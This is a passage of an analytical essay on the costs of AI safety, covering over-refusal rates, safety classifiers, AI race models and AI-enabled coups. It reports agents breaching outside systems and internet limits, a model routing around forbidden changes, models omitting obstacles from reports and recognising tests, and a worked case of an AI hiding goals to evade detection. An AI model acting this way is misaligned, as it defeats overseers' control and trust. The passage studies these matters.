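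Young also asks whether the tax will be lower for larger models. Some overlap between arrows is accidental, because a model has to fit many unrelated concepts into a limited number of dimensions. With m unrelated capabilities and d dimensions, this part of the tax rate averages about m/d. For 400 capabilities, it would be 0.1 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 40,000. It would not shrink if the number of capabilities grew as fast as the number of dimensions.

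The rest of the overlap comes from the tasks themselves, so increasing size does not remove it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. Knowledge of advanced chemistry also overlaps with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds.

This account assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions, that researchers have identified the right safety direction, that training shifts the numbers only slightly, and that a model packs unrelated concepts together more or less at random. It describes average behaviour, not what a determined attacker could extract. Young reports no new experiments and accepts that the earlier findings the account fits would also fit other theoretical models. Young proposes testing it by measuring the tax rate for one task in AI models of increasing size to see whether the rate keeps falling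 or levels off.

### Refusals as vetoes

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to training models. Whenever a step of safety training would undo some of the model's reasoning ability, the method removes the conflicting part of that step. One small model's average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while its average safety score rose from 44 to 93. Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the safety tax on reasoning.

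Safety training did, however, make the model refuse more harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. The original model refused 4.7% of these questions, and the safety-trained model refused 47.7%. Further training on harmless examples reduced this to 22.3%. The good reasoning scores appear to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores published with them match that version's.

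A refusal works like a veto because it stops the request and leaves the user with what they had before. Refusing a harmless request, which developers call over-refusal, is a false block, and giving a harmful answer is a false pass. Tests of mathematics or coding won't detect false blocks if none of the questions look dangerous enough to trigger a refusal.

On ordinary harmless requests, commercial models refuse far less often. Developers publish the rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded safely to 98.76% of requests that broke the rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. It refused 0.08% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Opus 4, a difference within the margin of error. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the rate rose to 0.23% for that model,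 which he thought acceptable. The refusals mostly involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

A new AI model sometimes reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also over-refused more. A month later it reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of safe responses while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. As in the screening model, a check that better distinguishes good requests from bad ones can reduce both errors.

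An average refusal rate over all requests doesn't show which kinds of request a model refuses. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to assess biological sequences, some of them for toxins and others harmless, and counted how often each model refused.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
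| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Suppose models refused real requests at these rates, and 999 of every 1,000 requests were harmless. For every 1,000 requests, Sonnet 5 would block about 310 more harmless ones than Opus 4.8 and 0.064 more harmful ones. The extra refusals would be worthwhile only if one harmful answer does at least as much damage as about 4,800 useful answers do good. That might be true of help with a biological weapon, but it would not be true of most requests. The comparison is rough because a model may refuse without having judged the sequence dangerous, as *BioFirewall* points out.

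Some people have no harmless way to reword their request, because the harmless task and the harmful one are technically the same. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Ben Linford, citing a report by the news site 404 Media, wrote in *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* that AI coding tools had begun refusing people who wanted to reverse-engineer devices they owned. This analysis can help an owner repair a device or help a thief break into it.

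A system that refuses every request would get a perfect score for stopping harm, so a test needs to count both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that does this, combining four public tests with one that checks whether refusals hold when users try to get around them.

### Cheaper filters and slower approvals

Anthropic also uses classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block those that break a set of written rules. An early version refused too much and needed a lot of computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an improved version that cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model.

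Safety filters hindered experts much more than other users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of general chemistry questions but 26% of very difficult ones. The paper attributes these mistakes mainly to the filters' limited understanding of chemistry, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of them.

A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported about 1% extra computing and a 0.05% refusal rate for harmless requests, based on a month of real use. That is about 500 refusals per million harmless requests, compared with the 3,800 that the first system added. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the new design uses a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that reads every conversation in full. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic's own staff.

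Checking in two stages lowers computing costs. The first check needs little extra computation because it uses numbers the model has already produced while working on its answer, and it passes anything suspicious to a more thorough check. Suppose the first check adds 0.5% to computing costs and flags 2% of harmless conversations, and the thorough check would add 25% if it read everything. If nearly all conversations are harmless, the two checks together add about 0.5% + 2% × 25%, or 1%. If the thorough check wrongly blocks 2.5% of the harmless conversations it reads, it blocks only 0.05% of all harmless ones.

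A conversation goes ahead if either check clears it, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, so the first check has to flag almost everything that might be harmful. This is acceptable because a false alarm there uses a little computing time instead of causing a refusal.

Developers can also vary the checks by user. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released one model in two forms that month. Anthropic says the general version, Claude Fable 5.2, triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than its predecessor. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and most of its users are organisations that Anthropic has verified. Verification raises the share of good requests, which justifies fewer checks under the screening model. Anthropic had reported in September that the earlier Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests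 about as often as other recent Claude models. Independent researchers whom Anthropic has not verified get the stricter version, even when they have good reasons for their requests.

Waiting for human approval slows an AI system down. The delay matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software and the internet. Suppose an agent could finish a job in 30 minutes but stops ten times for permission and waits six minutes each time. The job then takes 90 minutes. If the agent has to ask only before the two irreversible steps, the job takes 42 minutes. A person who receives ten requests for every job may also start approving them without reading them, in which case the extra hour adds very little safety.

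### Training that pays for itself

Some alignment work makes a system more useful. Leike reports that people comparing answers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. GPT-3 was hard to use because it had learned to continue text rather than to help people. Alignment training has also raised some models' scores on standard tests.

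This result mostly concerns training to follow instructions, and Leike warned that it left out any alignment tax from content restrictions. A company has a commercial reason to make its model follow instructions even if nobody cares about safety. It gains less from refusing paying customers, although a model that helped with a terrorist attack would be very bad for business. The combined alignment tax could therefore be negative even if refusals add to it.

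### Gaps in the rules

AI systems trained to follow rules sometimes find ways round them. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test in which the rules forbade certain changes. The model found a series of permitted steps that had the same effect as a forbidden change. The test counted this as a failure, though Anthropic also described it as the kind of creative problem-solving its testers valued. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic added to the rules that they were meant to prevent the change by any route.

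More serious cases followed in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests, and both companies paused some training. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past limits on its internet access. OpenAI also shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

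Artificial Analysis observes that in recent incidents, models have pursued whatever goal they were given persistently and resourcefully, often with harmful side effects. Governments do something similar when they issue a less visible memorandum instead of an executive order. In both cases, an actor pushing hard towards a goal uses options that the rules do not cover. The incidents don't show how often this happens, since companies disclose failures but not the far larger number of tasks that go as planned.

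### What training can change

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* distinguishes control over an AI system's motivations from control over its options. Constitutions mostly limit options, by requiring a signature or allowing a court to intervene. Voters can replace a president, but the constitution has to work with the ambitions of whoever wins. AI developers can limit a system's options with permissions and filters, and they can also try to change its motivations through training.

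Laws usually deter evasion by making it less worthwhile. Training could instead keep an AI system from wanting what is forbidden, so that it loses nothing by complying. In Tsebelis's terms, training can move a player's ideal point. If it brings the system's aims close enough to those of its overseers, the overseers will seldom want to block what the system wants to do, and gridlock from conflicting aims need not arise.

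Even if training makes an AI system well-meaning, a well-meaning reviewer can still misjudge a good plan and reject it, which is the situation Sah and Stiglitz modelled. Successful training therefore removes the losses caused by conflict, but not those caused by poor judgement.

The advantage over politics disappears if training hides the conflict instead of removing it. In the earlier evasion example, complying cost 10, evading cost 3 and the penalty was 20. A system with an unwanted goal could face the same choice, with retraining as the penalty. If it estimates a 0.4 chance of detection during a test, the expected cost of evasion is 11 and it complies. If it estimates a 0.2 chance in ordinary use, the expected cost is 7 and it evades. It would pass every test, and its alignment tax would look low because training had changed so little. An analysis based on Young's theory would miss this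 problem, because the theory takes the safety direction as given and covers only the cost of moving along it.

Developers have some reason to worry about this. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that the models it released in November 2026 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. That doesn't prove it has hidden goals, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested.

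If developers cannot rule out a hidden conflict, they have to limit the system's options as a constitution limits a government's. These limits block some requests and delay others. Members of a legislature usually want different things, so some of them may expose a colleague's plot. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model, which would share any hidden goal, so using some copies to check the others would add little protection.

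## Safety rules for AI companies in a race

A company that limits its AI systems bears the alignment tax, meaning the added expense and lost performance of making them safe, but the protection against a catastrophe extends to everyone, including competitors that took no precautions. The careful company may also lose customers to a more capable rival, along with the revenue it would have spent on safety. A company far ahead of the others can accept these losses for a while. Once a rival catches up, it may lose its lead with any month of extra care.

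### Speed against safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) built an economic model of companies racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of developing AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes catastrophe, which they call "doom", less likely.

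In a simpler, invented example, two companies with equal budgets choose how much to spend on speed, and one of them is certain to succeed. Each company's chance of being first is its share of their combined spending on speed. The probability that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe is 10%, plus 2 percentage points for every tenth of its budget that the winner spent on speed. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. If there is one, each company loses 300, whoever caused it.

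| Company A's budget for speed | Company B's budget for speed | Risk of catastrophe | A's expected result | B's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% | −20 | −20 |
| 10% | 50% | 18.7% | −41 | 11 |
| 10% | 26% | 14.3% | −19 | 18 |
| 10% | 10% | 12% | 8 | 8 |

The race settles in the first row, because neither company can do better by changing its own budget. If A alone becomes cautious, it loses another 21 and the risk hardly falls, since B will probably win anyway. But if B is certain that A will stay at 10%, B can win with less effort, and its best reply is to cut its speed budget to 26%. Both companies then do better than in the first row. Counting the two companies equally, they would do better still in the last row, but B would be tempted to go back to 26%, so an agreement to stay in the last row needs someone to enforce it.

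Now suppose more companies share the same total budget equally. With n companies, the risk settles at (1.4 − 1/n) / (5 − 1/n).

| Companies | Budget for speed | Risk of catastrophe | Average value of being first, counting the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 64% | 23% | 9 |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 83% | 27% | −6 |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk. When there are more than a critical number of companies, five in the example, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. With ten companies, each would prefer that nobody built AGI. But each expects to lose 72 if it stays in the race and 79 if it drops out, because the other nine would carry on and a catastrophe would hurt it anyway. Dziuda gave this explanation in an article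 by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches. It may also explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

### What governments could change

Reducing the number of companies makes the race safer in the model. In the example, going from five companies to two cuts the risk from 25% to 20%.

The effects of limiting resources, such as computing power, are harder to predict. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe more likely if the number of companies is above the critical number, but can make one less likely below it, because companies can put more into safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power might therefore make a race between two or three companies more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then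 supporting those that remain. A regulator would first need to know which side of the critical number the industry was on, which depends on how highly companies value winning and how much they fear a catastrophe.

Companies can also benefit from making a credible commitment, as in the third row of the first table. The commitment works only if rivals believe it and respond.

A public developer that puts safety first could also reduce the risk, but the benefit depends heavily on whether it drives a company out. If a public developer with an equal budget joins the two companies in the example and spends 10% on speed, the risk falls only from 20% to 19.6%, because the two companies speed up slightly. If it replaces one of three companies, the risk falls from 23% to 19.6%. UChicago Harris mentions that Switzerland is working on something similar.

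These results depend on assumptions about how a catastrophe happens. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, one of the three economists, had published a model in which two rivals are usually the worst case and additional ones make the race safer. In it, companies do not divide a budget. Each decides how loosely to restrict its technology, looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the chance of a catastrophe. A given level of restraint can last only if

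(n − 1)/n² × π/(1 + π/n) × α ≤ ε

Here n is the number of companies, π is the value of winning to the most reckless of them, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1, and α is how decisive a technical advantage is. ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls if companies loosen their restrictions by 1%. If π and α are both 1, the left side is 0.167 with two companies and 0.082 with ten. Ten companies could therefore keep to a level of restraint that two would abandon, because a small loosening is less likely to decide which of ten wins.

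Having a single developer is safest in both models, but it would leave one company with great power and no competitor. Polborn also found that all companies end up as reckless as the most reckless one wants to be. If an advantage is decisive enough, they all drop their restrictions as far as they can, even if winning matters far less to them than surviving. Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy has the same weakness, since one approval is enough to let a bad project through.

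Both models also assume that safety always puts a company at some disadvantage in the race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should make companies invest a good deal in preventing many kinds of accident, because a safer product is often a better one, but that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. The assumption is therefore most plausible for the disasters that the models are about.

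### Testing the model on 2026

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits the model closely. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a long lead gives up less by waiting, so this is the exception one would expect in a race. The change also shows a weakness of voluntary commitments, since Anthropic was the only veto player over its promise and could withdraw it without anyone's consent.

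The pauses that followed fit this account less well. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September.

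All these pauses followed break-ins or escapes by the companies' own AI systems. A company in that position has to worry about investigators and customers, so a pause protects the company as well as the public. The same is true of the release that OpenAI shelved, because customers don't want a system that exceeds its instructions. These cases show that companies will stop for a short time when carelessness harms them. They are weaker evidence that a company will make sacrifices for safety when most of the benefit goes to others.

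Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain that way. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training its next model, from November until at least January. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), Amodei put the usual gap between leading American companies at only a few months, so a six-week delay could use up much of a company's lead.

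The delay may have harmed the companies less than it appears. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that continuing smaller research projects made up for part of the lost time. The Chinese version, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's view that slowing down suits the companies, because each new model costs more and investors would like to see profits. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because a broker also began recommending the shares that day and Anthropic joined an MSCI share index.

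Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively, according to Lotz. After their pledges in September, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some customers were uneasy.

Anthropic may have hoped that its rivals would respond by slowing down, as in the model. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But a company gives up much less by proposing limits than by delaying, so it is too early to say that Anthropic's example has worked.

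The companies' calls for common rules fit the model better. In September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed it. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may want industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

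David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators, so that the rules would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI regulation in public. A company trapped in a race and a company trying to shut out rivals would both ask for regulation, so the details of the rules Anthropic asks for are better evidence of its motives than the request itself.

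On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In the example, such an agreement would not keep both companies at 10%, because either could gain by speeding up. Auditors might help if they told everyone which company had broken its word, since the others could then stop holding back.

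Information can also make a race worse. *Information Hazards in AI Races* shows that companies may relax if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn they are close. OpenAI has promised to publish a regular measure of how intelligent its models are. If the measure shows that a rival is just behind, both companies could feel more pressure to cut corners.

### The argument from rivalry with China

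A law that bound every American company would still not bind Chinese ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world depends on staying ahead. On this view, a slowdown in the United States would give China the lead and leave the risk of a catastrophe about the same. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues that this case for racing holds only if racing is the best way for the United States to make its values prevail even after China reacts, whether by obstructing the American project, starting its own or, in an extreme case, attacking first.

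Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, reduce the dispute to a few quantities. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance x, below a half, of being first. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

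(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 24. The table gives one country's expected payoff when c is 10 and when it is 30.

| This country's choice | Rival careful, c = 10 | Rival accelerates, c = 10 | Rival careful, c = 30 | Rival accelerates, c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 26 | 60 | 6 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 | 54 | 30 |

With c at 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. With c at 30, a country does best by copying its rival, so both can stay careful if each expects the other to.

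If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 24 in both cases, because the country suffers the shared loss whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its model on the same effect, in which the shared ruin does not affect either side's decision. A country that is sure its rival is racing may therefore race too, however great it thinks the danger is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in this position might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

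Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing are wrong about the payoffs, but accept that the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma if the supporters were right. In RAND's terms, they think c is larger and A − B smaller than the supporters assume. They argue that racing would make nuclear conflict more likely and leave too little time for safety research to work, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They also think racing makes the rival more likely to race. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

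In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would probably not let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike. Even a country far ahead could therefore not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, which suggests that the prize for winning the race is smaller. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so an exaggerated fear of a rival's lead could still cause a war.

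The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that companies are already cutting corners to keep up, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Secrecy would undermine Kreps's argument, because a fast race in which rivals hide their progress would combine the uncertainty she worries about with the corner-cutting Brundage describes.

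Cooperation is easier while AGI still seems distant. In RAND's repeated version of the game, countries choose between caution and racing in each round until one builds AGI, and they earn smaller returns from AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and these returns are higher under mutual caution than mutual racing, the threat of a permanent race can keep both countries cautious. As AGI gets closer, the benefit of being first outweighs these returns. Governments that wait until the danger is obvious may therefore find it harder to agree.

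The threat works only if each country can detect that the other is racing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, explain why this is difficult with AI. Civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would need access to companies' and armed forces' secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading countries and companies form a cartel that makes military AI systems recognisable, for example through special hardware.

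After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, and the two countries planned another exchange by November. In RAND's terms, talks could persuade both governments that c is large, which might turn the prisoner's dilemma into the easier game. But Trump also said that the United States would not be putting on the brakes, so China has little reason to expect restraint.

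In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha summarises Amodei's answer to the rivalry with China as a coalition of democracies that cooperates on chips, export controls and safety standards. Amodei does not propose waiting for China to agree. A longer lead over China would mean that a delay did the coalition less harm, but it would also give China more reason to catch up.

### Who would hold the veto

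Amodei wants Congress to pass binding rules for every frontier AI company, because he doubts that all of them will follow voluntary measures. His plan has five parts, according to UA.News. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside companies, as supervisors do in some banks. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve its successors. Nobody could train or deploy models above certain capability levels without suitable safeguards.

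Such a law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of restraint, since a company that waited would know that its American rivals were waiting too. It would also make the regulator a veto player over the whole industry, because the regulator would set the capability thresholds and could extend the waiting period considerably. If it judged badly, it would delay useful models from every company at once, so no competitor could offer the blocked product. The evaluators would not have a veto, but their findings could help the regulator tell dangerous models from safe ones.

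The law would also have to specify which companies it covers. Amodei wants it to apply only to those at or near the frontier but does not define the boundary. A low threshold would burden start-ups that pose little danger, while a high one might leave out a reckless company. In Polborn's model, one such company would be enough to make the others lower their safety standards to match.

OpenAI's plan has no equivalent of the regulator. Companies would prove they could manage the risks of one capability level before moving to the next, but UA.News points out that OpenAI does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The plan's strongest safeguard would then depend on each company vetoing its own progress.

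AI companies cannot make a binding agreement to slow down without legal risk, because it might be an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News. Competition law normally protects customers from companies that agree to hold back better products, but in this case it may block an agreement that would make everyone safer. However, an exemption would also be useful to companies that just wanted to compete less.

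A federal law would have to get past Congress and the president, and some companies do not want one. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, does not think the industry needs to slow down, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his chips. Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal ones. This would keep a weak federal law from setting the standard everywhere, but it would let more governments block the same model.

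Safety rules could bind Chinese companies only if China agreed to them. An AI treaty could take effect once a set number of countries had ratified it, as the American Constitution did with the states, so small countries could not block it. But it would do little to slow the race unless both the United States and China took part, so each would still hold a veto.

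## States that replace officials and soldiers with AI

Competition between countries also gives governments a reason to use AI, including for work that officials and soldiers do now. Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, stall or leak. A police officer who stays at home can help defeat an order he has no constitutional power to veto. Such informal vetoes depend on the ruler needing human help.

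### Refusals in Seoul

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, had proposed 22 motions to impeach officials, and was trying to cut his budget. According to the translated verdict in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Constitutional Court later accepted that Yoon felt the government was paralysed but held that he could not use soldiers to resolve political gridlock.

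South Korea's constitution lets a majority of the Assembly, 151 of its 300 members, order the president to lift martial law. Yoon sent soldiers and police to stop the vote and told a commander to break down the doors and drag the members out. About 190 members got in anyway and voted unanimously to end martial law. With 40 fewer members, the vote would have failed. The court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police".

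In *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, Won (2025) describes several refusals that night. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled Seoul's airspace, turned back the army's helicopters three times because nobody would clearly explain their purpose. Won says this delayed them by 40 minutes, although Kyunghyang Shinmun reports a delay of about 12. A military lawyer and her six colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored Yoon's request to help arrest politicians and later told lawmakers about it. Soldiers sent to the election commission went to a nearby shop and ate instant noodles, according to a lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times (2024). They left the servers alone, but the court found that troops there had taken staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems.

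Others resisted less or not at all. The national police chief did not arrest lawmakers, but his officers blockaded the Assembly. The Constitutional Court removed him for following orders he knew were unlawful, according to Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*. Won praises another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, for telling his troops not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. A special prosecutor had decided that Cho's conduct was passive or amounted to a refusal, but prosecutors charged him in August 2026 because, before giving that order, he had sent troops towards the building with batons, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.

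In April 2026 the Seoul High Court ruled that officials need not follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. But an officer who receives an order at 11 p.m. has to guess whether a judge would find it unlawful. Officials can also use informal vetoes against lawful orders, as school officials in the American South did when they delayed desegregation for years after *Brown v. Board of Education*.

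### Formal vetoes without informal ones

Tsebelis's model shows what a ruler gains when officials and soldiers cannot refuse orders. Suppose repression stands at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The president wants 8, and the legislature, which his party controls, wants 7. Both prefer 8 to 2, so the president gets 8. If he also needs the army, and the soldiers want 3, they will accept nothing above 4, so he gets only 4. If obedient machines replace the soldiers, he can have 8 again, even though the constitution and the number of formal veto players have not changed.

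Tsebelis left armies out of his comparisons between countries, assuming that such differences would cancel out. That assumption would fail if many governments replaced soldiers and officials with AI, because the changes would all go in the same direction.

The screening model illustrates how useful these refusals can be. Suppose an order has to pass through ten people, each of whom carries out 99.9% of lawful orders and 90% of unlawful ones. About 99% of lawful orders succeed, but only 35% of unlawful ones do, which makes the ten people a far better check than any in the earlier examples. If an obedient AI system takes over eight of the ten jobs, 81% of unlawful orders succeed. Real officials may be less discerning, as the resistance to desegregation suggests, and they may not judge independently.

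### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They reason that, until now, anyone seizing power has needed many other people to fight and to run the government. Those people could refuse, which limited what a would-be dictator could do. If AI becomes able to do their work, whoever controls it will need far fewer of them.

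They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into its models, which might then pass it on to later models they help build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. An autocrat with an obedient machine army would also no longer have to weaken his forces to protect himself from his generals.

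The argument depends heavily on AI being able to replace people in many jobs, including those that require physical force. Today's systems cannot run an army. But several of the people who resisted Yoon had desk jobs, where they controlled airspace, gave legal advice or were supposed to track people down. AI could take over such work well before robots can storm a parliament.

### Gradual disempowerment

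*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose influence over their governments without anyone planning a coup. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because voters can remove them, and partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. AI would reduce that need. A government that refused to use AI might fall behind its rivals, so most would adopt it. Officials would then have less reason to care what citizens want, and citizens would have less power over them.

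Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. Efforts to fix one problem could make another worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would become dependent on the government. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could eventually lose control of its future permanently, and they say nobody has a plausible plan to prevent this.

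The closest real parallel to states that replace officials and soldiers with AI is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from oil or other resources. Because it depends less on taxpayers, it can often ignore its citizens more easily. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has remained a democracy despite its great oil wealth. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Norway's experience shows that established institutions can survive a large income from resources, but not whether they would survive if the state needed hardly anyone.

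*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or a public backlash could interrupt it. An interruption might give people time to respond, but a government that had already replaced its officials might not hire them back. A crisis could also lead it to automate faster.

The two arguments support different precautions. Inspectors who search AI systems for hidden loyalties might prevent a coup, but they would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because every system might be doing exactly what its operators asked.

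### Systems that refuse, and rivals with AI

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as some of the officers in Seoul did. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). As *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* explains, the document compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude not to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

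A writer for Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits a ruler's power to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's document does not aim to do this. Anthropic can rewrite the document, and a government that dislikes its model's refusals can buy another developer's system or train its own.

Copies of one model are also likely to share the same weaknesses. In the earlier example, ten people stopped about 65% of unlawful orders. A single model that refused 65% of them would stop as many on average, but anyone who found a wording that got past one copy could probably use it on all of them. In Seoul, by contrast, the plan had to get past people with different jobs, information and consciences.

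Training a system to refuse can cause false blocks too. Colonel Kim asked why the helicopters were coming and refused when he did not get a clear answer, so he did not have to decide whether martial law was legal. An AI system could apply the same rule, but it might then hold up a real rescue because a frightened official had explained it badly.

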